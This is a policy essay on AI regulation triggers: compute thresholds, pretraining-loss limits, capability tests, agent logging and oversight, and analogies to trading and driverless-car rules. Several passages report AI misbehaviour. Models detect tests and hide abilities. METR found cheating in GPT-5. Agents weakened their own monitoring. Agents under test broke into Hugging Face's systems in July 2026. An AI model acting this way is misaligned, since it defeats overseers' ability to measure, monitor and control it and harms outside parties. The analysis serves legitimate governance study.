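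Limiting the lower threshold to companies above a certain revenue or research budget, as SB 27 does, would answer most of Sacks's objection. The exemption would have to cover firms that fine-tune other companies' models, and like any test of company size, the limit would miss a small developer with a dangerous model. Even so, a 10^25 threshold would add the most at larger companies, which have the best algorithms and can do the most with a small training run. At the sixfold rate, however, lowering the threshold tenfold makes up for only about 15 months of progress, so Congress would have to lower it again in 2028 to keep up.

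### Compute as an input to research

Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it to discover better algorithms as well as to train models. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, many of which fail. The final model's training compute doesn't include those experiments, although much of the model's efficiency came from them.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this process from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher:

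software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI. Doubling research compute alone would make progress about 37% faster (2^0.45 ≈ 1.37). Cutting it to a quarter would slow progress to about 54% of its former speed (0.25^0.45 ≈ 0.54). If the exponents are roughly right, a limit on research compute would slow a company considerably, but by a much smaller percentage than the cut in compute.

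Tadepalli applies the model to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. He argues that a company whose researchers get more done with AI will also buy more compute for their experiments. When he allows for that, AI's share falls to less than half, which he takes as a reason to regulate research compute. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement, because Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

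A company's total research compute may predict the abilities of its future models better than any single training run. The total includes failed experiments, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and the training of teacher models, so a developer couldn't lower it by moving work from one category to another. A company with very efficient algorithms would still have a high total if it needed a lot of compute to find them. The argument is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it by comparing companies' research compute with the abilities of the models they later released.

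The data for such a test are only starting to appear. The allocation of compute is one of three measures that Anthropic proposes to make public in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Someone must also decide which work counts. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather include some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI progress, and they note that the simplest definition would include everything a company does. That definition would be easy to check but would penalise a company for serving more customers or doing more safety research.

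Compute totals for the leading companies would miss a good deal of AI activity elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Most of the rest may never go into a frontier model, but some of it is available to anyone who learns the leading companies' methods. A regulator also can't tell from a company's total which of its models can break into a computer network, so a regulator that used totals to choose companies for inspection would still need to test their models.

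## Could measured capability replace compute as the trigger?

A regulator that has to test models anyway could use measured capability as the trigger instead of training compute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, says President Biden's 2023 executive order did this in its main definition, which covered models that perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. A government could judge capability by how well a model predicts text, by its results on dangerous tasks, or case by case, at officials' discretion.

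### Limits on pretraining loss

During pretraining, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. To calculate its loss, researchers take a text of N tokens that the model hasn't seen and note the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Perplexity is e^loss, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test text and that GPT-6.2 Astra has 0.761. If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

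In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures on 22 November and proposed perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. As Kaplan describes the idea, companies would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. OpenAI already has an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732 on its own text. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), the company's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February. If the next limit were 0.70, OpenAI would reach it in about eleven weeks at that rate.

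The main advantage of a loss threshold over a compute threshold is that it would still apply to a capable model that better algorithms made possible with less compute, because loss measures the result of pretraining rather than its inputs. Kaplan, who disagrees with Pachocki about limits, agrees that loss now reflects ability much better than total training compute does. A developer can also measure loss during pretraining, before any reinforcement learning.

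Loss also takes longer to reach a ceiling than ordinary test scores do. On MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Understanding AI, a newsletter, points out that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan's first objection is that loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, gives the figures from Anthropic's charts:

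| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

*Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own code, so Claude's loss can't be compared with GPT's. Among OpenAI's models, a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

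The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which builds on Ho and colleagues' single scale for models and tests. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, each model has an ability θ and each benchmark a difficulty b and a steepness a, and the expected result is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The method finds the values that best fit all the known results. Anthropic uses many private benchmarks, but its scores for o1 and o3 are within two points of Epoch AI's public ones. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that rate, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals more than a year and a half of progress, though the two models have almost the same loss.

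These examples come from 2024 and early 2025, when reasoning training was new and brought large gains. Anthropic's recent models fit the proposal much better. The charts give both a loss and a score for seven of them, from Fable 5 in June 2026 to an unreleased model in November, and the model with the lower loss has the higher score in every pair but one. The exception is an unreleased August model, which has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but also a slightly lower score (175.8 against 177.4). Loss is therefore a fairly good guide to capability within one company while its reinforcement learning stays similar, but a poor one when the training method changes.

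The size of a fall in loss is harder to interpret. According to 机器之心's account of the METR analysis, OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before, but capability scores have not accelerated nearly as much. So nobody could say how much capability separates one loss limit from the next. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

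### How a company could respond to a limit

If a limit is based on loss, a company benefits when its loss looks worse than it is. Kaplan thinks this would be easy to do. The company could change how it lowers the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or leave the test text in a format that the model handles badly. Reinforcement learning could then bring the finished model up to full capability. A worse loss figure does the company almost no harm because customers don't pay for low loss, whereas a worse capability score usually means a worse product.

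Even an honest company can change its model's loss by changing the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose one tokenizer splits a text into 250 tokens and the model's average loss is 0.90 per token, for a total of 225. Another splits the same text into 200 longer tokens. A model that predicts the text equally well still has a total loss of 225, but its average is 1.125. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this difference. A regulator would also need its own test text, kept out of everyone's training data, because OpenAI and Anthropic use private code that outsiders can't use to check the results.

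Kaplan's third objection is that limits on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in one environment's reward can teach a model to chase scores. He cites an automated audit of four models that went through later training together. Their misalignment scores, where lower is better, fell as the base model got stronger: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

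This is weak evidence, as Kaplan partly concedes. Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at detecting that it was being tested, so it may have behaved well partly because it detected the test. The comparison also doesn't vary the amount of reinforcement learning, which a limit would change.

OpenAI has the opposite worry, because it found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which gives a monitor less to read. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors improve too. He may be right, but only if companies are willing to pay for monitors about as capable as the models they watch.

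*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that a limit would also leave a company free to look for better training methods while it waited. The company could then make up the lost time quickly once the limit rose.

Most of these objections are weaker if loss only triggers a rule. A company that has to file a safety plan when its loss crosses a threshold has much less reason to distort the figure than one that has to stop training.

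### Testing for dangerous abilities

A capability evaluation measures what a regulator cares about. The simplest kind gives a model questions or practical tasks, such as breaking into a test server. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, also describes "threat simulations", in which novices try to carry out simulated versions of the main steps of, say, a biological attack. Only some have access to the model, and the difference in success rates between those with and without it is the model's contribution.

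These trials are hard to turn into a legal threshold. Suppose 100 people attempt a task without the model and 20 succeed, while 35 of another 100 succeed with it. The difference is 15 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 27. If the law applied above 10 points, the trial couldn't settle whether the law covered the model. Narrowing the interval to 5 points on either side of the estimate would take about 600 people in each group.

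The 2026 International AI Safety Report divides the risks of frontier AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress. Evaluations can help with the first two, but they can do little about systemic risks such as mass job losses, which depend on how many people and companies use AI rather than on one model's abilities.

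The result also depends on how hard the testers try. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) makes separate forecasts for low and high "elicitation", the work put into improving an agent's scaffolding, tools and prompts. For its charts, Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one, so some of Fable 5.2's three-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra (179.4 to 176.4) may come from the difference in settings.

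The number of attempts matters as much. If a model can break into a server on 2% of tries, one attempt will probably fail, but the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The model is therefore a capable hacking tool for an attacker who can pay for 100 attempts. A legal definition would have to specify the tools, time and number of attempts, and allow more of each as inference gets cheaper.

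### Tests that come too late or mislead

A developer can test a partly trained model, but later reinforcement learning can change the result a lot. A full evaluation therefore has to wait until most of the training is over. By then the developer may have been using the model internally for some time. Anthropic's unreleased November model scored 186.3, almost seven points above any model it sells, and the company already uses it internally.

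A rule requiring tests only before public release would not yet apply to that model. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's and could test such models earlier. Kaplan also supports a pause, similar to the delay in SB 27, before a company uses a new model for its own research.

A model that recognises a test may hide an ability. When METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it used another AI to read the model's reasoning. METR concluded, partly from OpenAI's answers to a checklist, that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, but it also found many cases of cheating (*Progress Report*, 2025).

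This check works only while a model's reasoning is honest and readable, and both conditions have weakened. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is somewhat harder to read than that of earlier models, and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 is better than its predecessors at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Probes of a model's internal activations might eventually help, but nobody has shown that they can reliably detect a hidden ability.

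Passing a capability test is much better evidence than failing one. If a model breaks into a well-secured test server without access to the answer, it can break into servers. If it fails, it may lack the ability or the right tools, or it may not have made a full attempt.

Companies mostly use evaluations to argue that a model's abilities are too limited to be very dangerous. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that this is becoming impossible as models solve nearly everything testers can devise. A legal trigger doesn't need to show that a model's abilities are limited. It can cover any model that passes a capability test, but it shouldn't exempt a model just because it failed one.

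Someone also has to keep the tests up to date. American export controls in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second, and *Legal Considerations* recounts how officials had to raise the threshold repeatedly until the measure became useless. An agency can usually change a rule faster than Congress can, but the usual process still takes several months to several years.

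The agency's authority to define the tests would also have to be explicit. In 2011 a court accepted the Department of Energy's view that "small electric motors" included those of up to 3 horsepower, because courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024. If Congress wrote "dangerous capability" into a law without clearly telling an agency to define it, judges might choose the tests instead.

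### The June 2026 withdrawal

Officials can also act without a fixed measure. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI that called for a "voluntary framework" and said it did not authorise any mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The export controls barred foreigners from using Fable 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026), but Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone. The models returned on 1 July.

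The legal basis was doubtful. The government seems to have reasoned that giving a foreigner access to a controlled technology counts as exporting it, even inside the United States. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls this a strained use of the regulations. The department might instead have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the category for model weights came from a Biden-era rule that the administration itself had rescinded in May 2025.

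Two weeks after the Anthropic order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had given the government, and said officials had asked for the restriction. On 8 July the administration allowed a wider release. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August, but it had still not published it when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) discussed it in Lawfare in October. Nobody outside the process could tell which models the framework covered.

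Conner, of the Center for American Progress, argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, although no single step created one. The government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the company may release it. Companies that have seen Anthropic lose its best products for 19 days will treat the government's requests as orders.

The centre is a liberal think tank that often criticises the administration, but the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) reached much the same conclusion. It called the arrangement a "licensing system in disguise" and considered it worse than formal licensing because a company has no decision to challenge. The evidence of coercion is partly circumstantial, since OpenAI agreed to the request. But OpenAI waited for permission, and the essential feature of a licence is that a company needs permission before release.

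### Flexibility and predictability

The case for official judgement is that it let the government act quickly on a danger that no existing threshold described. Anthropic had announced in April that a Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. A legislature would have needed months to define that ability in law. The Commerce Department acted without waiting for a definition or needing to know how much compute Anthropic had used. Even the Center for American Progress thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

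However, a company can't comply in advance with a standard it doesn't know. The newsletter post *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* says the framework's benchmark is classified, so a developer can find out whether the framework covers a model only by approaching the government. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the system "almost vibes-based" and said the government had not hired the experts it needed. Some in the industry wanted Biden-style regulation back by late June, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

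Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over a Pentagon contract when it restricted the company's models, so outsiders can't tell how much of the decision was about hacking. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the order "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts". Anthropic called that same month for a government power to block risky models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted that power to come with outside assessments and protection against arbitrary decisions.

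Congress could write such a power into law. The Center for American Progress suggests a temporary restriction with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Officials could still respond to an unforeseen ability, but they would have to give reasons, which a judge could reject. The European Commission's power to designate models is less drastic, and the Commission has to consider criteria listed in the AI Act.

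A statute could also tie official judgement to novelty. American law bars companies from making a "new" chemical without clearance, and the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of existing ones. *Legal Considerations* suggests a similar test for AI, under which a model would stop being "frontier" once regulators understood it. But almost every release is new in some way, so officials would still need a measure to decide which differences matter.

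### What could trigger a rule before release

Of the three measures, only pretraining loss is available early enough to serve as a trigger while a model is still in training. It works best alongside compute, because loss reflects gains from more efficient algorithms that compute doesn't measure, while California's compute count includes reinforcement learning, which takes place after pretraining.

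Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, below California's threshold. The regulator could name an older open-weight model as the benchmark instead of setting an absolute figure. It would run both models on the same private text and cover the new one if it predicted the text better. The developer would then have to plan its safety measures and prepare for testing before training ended. If a break-in succeeded during those tests, it could trigger stricter duties, or give officials the evidence to delay release and defend the delay in court.

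This arrangement would still miss a model like o3 if its developer kept total compute below the threshold. o3's base model was no better than GPT-4o's at predicting text, and most of o3's ability came from later training. Only a test of the finished model would reveal that ability, and the developer would have no duty to run one unless the rule already covered the developer for another reason, such as its research spending.

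## Can an agent's actions be recorded, counted and attributed?

A rule on actions would cover a model like o3 regardless of how its developer trained it, but only if somebody can see what the model does. If a firm's bookkeeping agent pays $40,000 to a fraudster, an investigator needs a log of the actions taken, a way to tell which agent took them and a record of who instructed that agent. To prevent the payment, a person or program must also be able to block it.

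Few laws require anyone to record, count or attribute an agent's actions. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines the European AI Act's compute threshold, President Biden's revoked executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice for frontier AI. None of them attaches a duty to inference. California's SB 53 does require developers to report critical safety incidents, which can happen while a model is in use, but it doesn't require anyone to log ordinary actions. The AI Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems include automatic logging, but they might not cover a bookkeeping agent.

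### What model providers already offer

Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control a model in use, and classes 15 of them as "currently deployable". The label means only that at least one major provider already runs the underlying technology. These are the ones that matter most for rules on actions:

| Mechanism | Who controls it | Ansari's rating | If the model runs on the user's own machine |
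|---|---|---|---|
| Token count for each request | Developer or cloud provider | Deployable | No outsider sees it |
| Customer identity and request logs | Developer or cloud provider | Deployable | No outsider sees them |
| Signed reasoning and tool calls | Developer or cloud provider | Deployable in a limited form | No provider signs anything |
| Permission checks on actions | Mostly the firm running the agent | Deployable | User can remove them |
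| Sandbox that isolates the agent's code | Mostly the firm running the agent | Deployable | User can remove it |
| Suspension of an account or model | Developer or cloud provider | Deployable | Nobody can suspend it |
| Proof from secure hardware of which model ran | Cloud provider | Two to three years away | Needs the user's cooperation |
| Cryptographic proof of how a model produced an output | Developer or cloud provider | Five to ten years away | Needs the user's cooperation |

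The ratings are based on what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon said in their documentation in May 2026. A second rater scored seven of the 20 mechanisms, agreed with Ansari on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. The ratings are therefore a fair guide to what companies sell, but they don't show how well the mechanisms would work for a regulator.

### Logs and counts

Providers bill by the token, so they already count tokens for every request. They also keep some of the content for a limited time. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and the standard period at Google's cloud service is 90 days. If a victim heard about a break-in 84 days after it happened, as Services Australia did, a 30-day log would no longer cover it.

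Counting actions is harder than counting tokens. A provider can see each tool call its model outputs, but Anthropic has no reliable way to tell which of its customers' requests belong to the same agent, so it couldn't enforce a cap of 200 actions in a row. If an agent switched between two companies' models, neither company would see the total. The firm running the agent could count actions much more easily, because every step passes through its controller program. The law would still have to define a single action.

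A provider also doesn't see what happens after the model's request. Anthropic can't tell, for example, whether the financial trades Claude orders take place. In the bookkeeping case, the provider's log would contain the request to pay, the firm's controller would record whether anyone approved it, and only the bank's log would show where the money went. An investigator would need all three logs, with matching times and reference numbers.

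Even a complete log is mostly useful after the event. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, distinguishes between setting the agent's task and permissions beforehand, monitoring it during the work, and auditing it afterwards. It finds each necessary but limited, and argues that effective oversight also requires people who understand the system and can intervene in time.

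### Which agent, and on whose instructions

Providers verify the customer's account, which may belong to a company running thousands of agents. This check is enough for many purposes. If the bookkeeping agent sends false invoices, the firm's customers know whom to sue without knowing which copy of which model wrote them. An identity for each agent matters more when the firm wants to blame the developer, or when a website receives traffic from an agent whose owner it doesn't know.

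Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, notes that a victim may not realise an agent was involved. The brief recommends mandatory logs and suggests identifiers for agents. An identifier helps only if the other party can verify it and has a reason to insist on it, since a fraudster's agent won't present one unprompted. A bank could refuse instructions from unidentified agents, but only if it could tell that an agent had sent them.

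Current signatures don't let outsiders attribute an agent's actions. Anthropic signs Claude's reasoning so that when a customer sends it back, Anthropic's service can check that Claude produced it. Google does something similar for Gemini's reasoning and tool calls. A bank that receives a payment order can't use either signature to find out who sent it. Ansari acknowledges that no provider has deployed a stronger form of proof that outsiders can verify.

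Records of who instructed an agent are the least developed. When an owner instructs one agent and it passes part of the task to a second, an investigator needs to trace the task back to the owner. Ansari considered adding verified chains of delegation to the list but left them out, having found at most one academic source and no provider that offered them.

Instructions also account for only part of what an agent does. Research by Anthropic that used an AI classifier found that, in coding sessions with Claude, users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. The owner may have written only "pay the outstanding invoices", which is a lawful instruction. The forged invoice caused the loss, so a useful log has to include what the agent read as well as what its owner told it.

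### Where someone can block an action

The developer can use its service to refuse a request, limit how many a customer sends or close the account. It can act quickly, but it often knows little about the customer's business. For example, a $40,000 payment to a new supplier looks the same to a developer such as Anthropic whether or not the supplier is real.

A cloud provider that hosts the model can add its own controls. Google, for instance, logs prompts and responses for 60 days when customers use certain powerful models on its service, including Claude Mythos and Fable, regardless of Anthropic's own data retention policy. A cloud company that only rents out chips sees much less. It can switch the machines off, but it usually can't single out one payment an agent makes.

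The firm's controller program can check every action against a list of permissions and has access to the firm's supplier records. The controller is the best place for detailed rules, but the firm has the most to gain from loosening them when they slow the work.

The last opportunity comes in the software that the agent calls, such as the bank's payment system. The bank can hold a payment without knowing whether a model requested it, or which one.

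### Models that run on the user's own machine

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's service or the cloud. Ansari rates 13 of the 20 mechanisms as adequate against a user with few resources, six against one with moderate resources and three against a state. When the adversary also runs the model, the numbers fall to nine, two and none.

Fine-tuning can also remove the refusals that a developer trained into the model, but it doesn't affect a filter, sandbox or account limit that runs separately on somebody else's computers. A rule that relies on the model's behaviour is therefore much easier to defeat than one that relies on an outside check.

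For models that run entirely on a user's machine, Ansari would fall back on chip controls. Those may be necessary for some risks, but Ansari is too quick to abandon controls on the software that agents call. A local model can write a payment order without anyone knowing, but it can't move money until a bank accepts the order. The same is true of registering a company or buying a controlled chemical, provided the seller checks.

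### How closely people watch agents now

In Anthropic's February 2026 study, about 80% of actions by its customers' agents came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% of actions appeared to involve a human in some way. The 73% is an upper bound, because the AI classifier sometimes misclassified actions as involving a human.

Humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, such as finding unknown software flaws. A safety regulator would want the opposite, but the drop is understandable because complex tasks have too many steps for a person to follow.

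The study also found that, among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude may have needed less correction, but the number would also have fallen if people had stopped paying attention, and a count of interventions can't distinguish between the two. A better test would be to plant deliberate errors in the agents' work and measure how many the reviewers catch.

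In September 2026, Anthropic released a first snapshot of how well it oversees agents on its own systems, another of its three proposed public measures. It has promised to admit outside evaluators, who would monitor these figures and report incidents. This would clearly improve on self-reporting, provided the evaluators can see the raw logs and choose what to examine.

### The cost of logging, and privacy

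Storing logs costs much less than reading them. Suppose a provider's customers run agents that perform 200 million actions a day, and each action's record is 1,000 tokens, or about 4 kilobytes. Thirty days of records would fill 24 terabytes and cost roughly $480 a month to store, at an illustrative price of two cents per gigabyte. Having an AI monitor read every record would cost $100,000 a day at 50 cents per million tokens.

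Handling false alarms would cost even more. If the monitor wrongly flagged one harmless action in a thousand, people would have about 200,000 alerts to check each day, which would take more than 400 full-time staff at one minute per alert. Checking only the 0.8% of actions that appear irreversible would cut this to about 1,600 alerts, which four people could handle, but the monitor would again miss harmful plans made up of reversible steps.

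The other objection is privacy. A bookkeeping agent's log contains salaries, bank details and customers' names, and a personal assistant's log may contain medical letters. Ansari considers monitoring individual requests legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and says it is unresolved whether existing privacy laws allow as much monitoring as effective enforcement would need.

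Companies are trying to detect misuse without keeping customers' data. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that Anthropic has released a public test version of a product for doing this, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Such a system could help stop misuse as it happens, but if the provider keeps nothing, an investigator three months later has to rely on the customer's own records.

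The law could make the customer keep the log, as it does with accounts, and hand it over only when a court or regulator has grounds to ask. To make tampering detectable, the customer could send the provider a hash of each day's log. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. The provider would learn nothing about the customer's invoices from the hash, but an investigator could use it to check whether anyone had edited the log later. This wouldn't catch a customer who never logged an action, so the investigator would still need to compare the log with the bank's records.

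### Orders to a stock exchange

Computer programs have long traded shares without a person approving each order. The main American safeguard is Rule 15c3-5, the "market access rule", which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the rule covers brokers that can trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection.

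The rule's text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires controls reasonably designed to reject an order before it enters the market in any of these cases:

- It would take the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit.
- Its price or size is outside a sensible range.
- It appears to duplicate another order.

For example, if a customer with a $10 million limit has already used $9.8 million, the broker's system must reject an order for 5,000 shares at $50, because it would bring the total to $10.05 million. The check doesn't depend on why the customer's program placed the order or how anyone built the program, and it also applies to orders that a person typed.

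The financial checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't switch them off. Surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades, and the broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. FINRA's *Market Access*, guidance from the brokerage industry's own regulator, describes the aim as protecting other traders and the financial system as well as the broker.

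The rule was already in force when the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's October 2013 order against the company, Knight had installed new trading software but missed one of its eight servers. Obsolete code on that server started running and kept sending orders for customer requests it had already filled. It sent more than 4 million orders for 212 requests.

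Knight had no adequate check at the last step before orders reached the exchange, where a program could have compared them with customers' requests or stopped them at a capital limit. Before the market opened, the company's systems had sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the fault, but nobody acted on them. The legal duty to have a check and the record of the problem did not help without a working control.

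The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. Knight itself bore the trading loss, which was almost 40 times as large as the fine, so it already had a much stronger reason to prevent the loss. An AI developer whose agent harms strangers may have no comparable incentive.

### Driverless cars in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires a company to hold a permit before it tests driverless cars or offers them to the public. The permit makes one company answerable for every car in its fleet. Ordinary traffic tickets go to a driver, so a 2024 state law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see a driverless car break a traffic rule.

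On 5 November 2026, three Waymo robotaxis entered a section of Highway 101 that was closed for construction, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). Another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. On 11 November, the California DMV banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures.

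*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) explains that the restriction applies to Waymo's permits for both driverless testing and public service. The cars could still use city streets. The DMV removed only one part of the cars' action space, and it didn't need to know how Waymo had trained its software or even why the cars had made the mistake.

Waymo then stopped all its freeway driving, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The DMV had no power over the cars in Phoenix or Miami, but they presumably had much the same software and so the same fault.

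The DMV also acted before there were any injuries or collisions on Highway 101, according to Waymo. Liability would have done little at that point, as with the Medicare breach. But the department was responding to a pattern that earlier measures had failed to stop. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that this was the second halt to the company's freeway rides in California in 2026. Regulators who act on conduct can tolerate some repeated mistakes when each is small, but this would be a poor way to learn about a catastrophe.

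Britain has gone further in deciding who is responsible. According to Interface, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the manufacturer or software developer responsible for how a car drives itself, and the person in the car is not criminally liable. An earlier law requires insurers to compensate victims quickly and lets them recover the money from whoever was at fault. Manufacturers must also share operating data so that insurers and courts can determine who was at fault.

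### What carries over to general-purpose agents

Conduct rules work in automated trading and driving largely because the machines can do only a few kinds of thing. A share order has a price, a quantity and a direction, and a program can check all of them in a fraction of a second. Driving is much more complicated, but a self-driving car's actions are still limited to driving. A general-purpose agent that can run code isn't limited in this way, though many of its individual tools are. A payment, for example, has an amount and a recipient, so a bank can check it much as a broker checks an order.

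Both fields also have an obvious party to regulate, the broker at the exchange or the permit holder. This is partly true of hosted models, since a few companies run the most capable ones. It isn't true of open-weight models, or of systems in which a firm combines several providers' models with its own software. In those cases, the nearest equivalent is the bank or other service that carries out the action.

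The third advantage is that people see the harm quickly. Knight's losses appeared within minutes, and other drivers can film a car in the wrong place. Some harm from agents is equally visible, such as money missing from an account. But data theft, a hidden flaw in a program or slow manipulation of a user may go unnoticed for months, and by then the logs may no longer exist.

The trading model is therefore most promising for actions that already pass through a gateway. A law could require banks to hold large payments to new recipients until a person confirms them, whether a person or software sent the order. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes proposals for infrastructure that would make some agents' actions reversible, and a 24-hour delay on such payments would be a fairly simple way to do this. The delay would have stopped the $40,000 payment if anyone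 had checked the invoice in that time. It would also delay payments by people who have never used an agent, so the threshold would have to be high enough to exempt most ordinary payments.

Gateways are much less effective against an agent that breaks into a computer, because it deliberately avoids the checks that its owner and the victim set up. They also do little about agents working inside a developer's own research systems. A regulator can hold a single company responsible for those agents, but they can take a very wide range of actions, and outsiders may never see the harm. Agents have sometimes weakened their own monitoring, so the developer would need to send the agents' logs to a separate system that the agents can't alter, and give outside inspectors direct access to it.

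## Which rules covered the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were running inside OpenAI's research environment, where checks by banks and other gateways can do little. OpenAI and outside investigators have published detailed accounts, which make it possible to work out which existing rules applied, which proposed rules would have applied, and whether any would have worked in time.

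### The break-in and the warnings before it

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the test with fewer safeguards than its products have, to measure what the models could do. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

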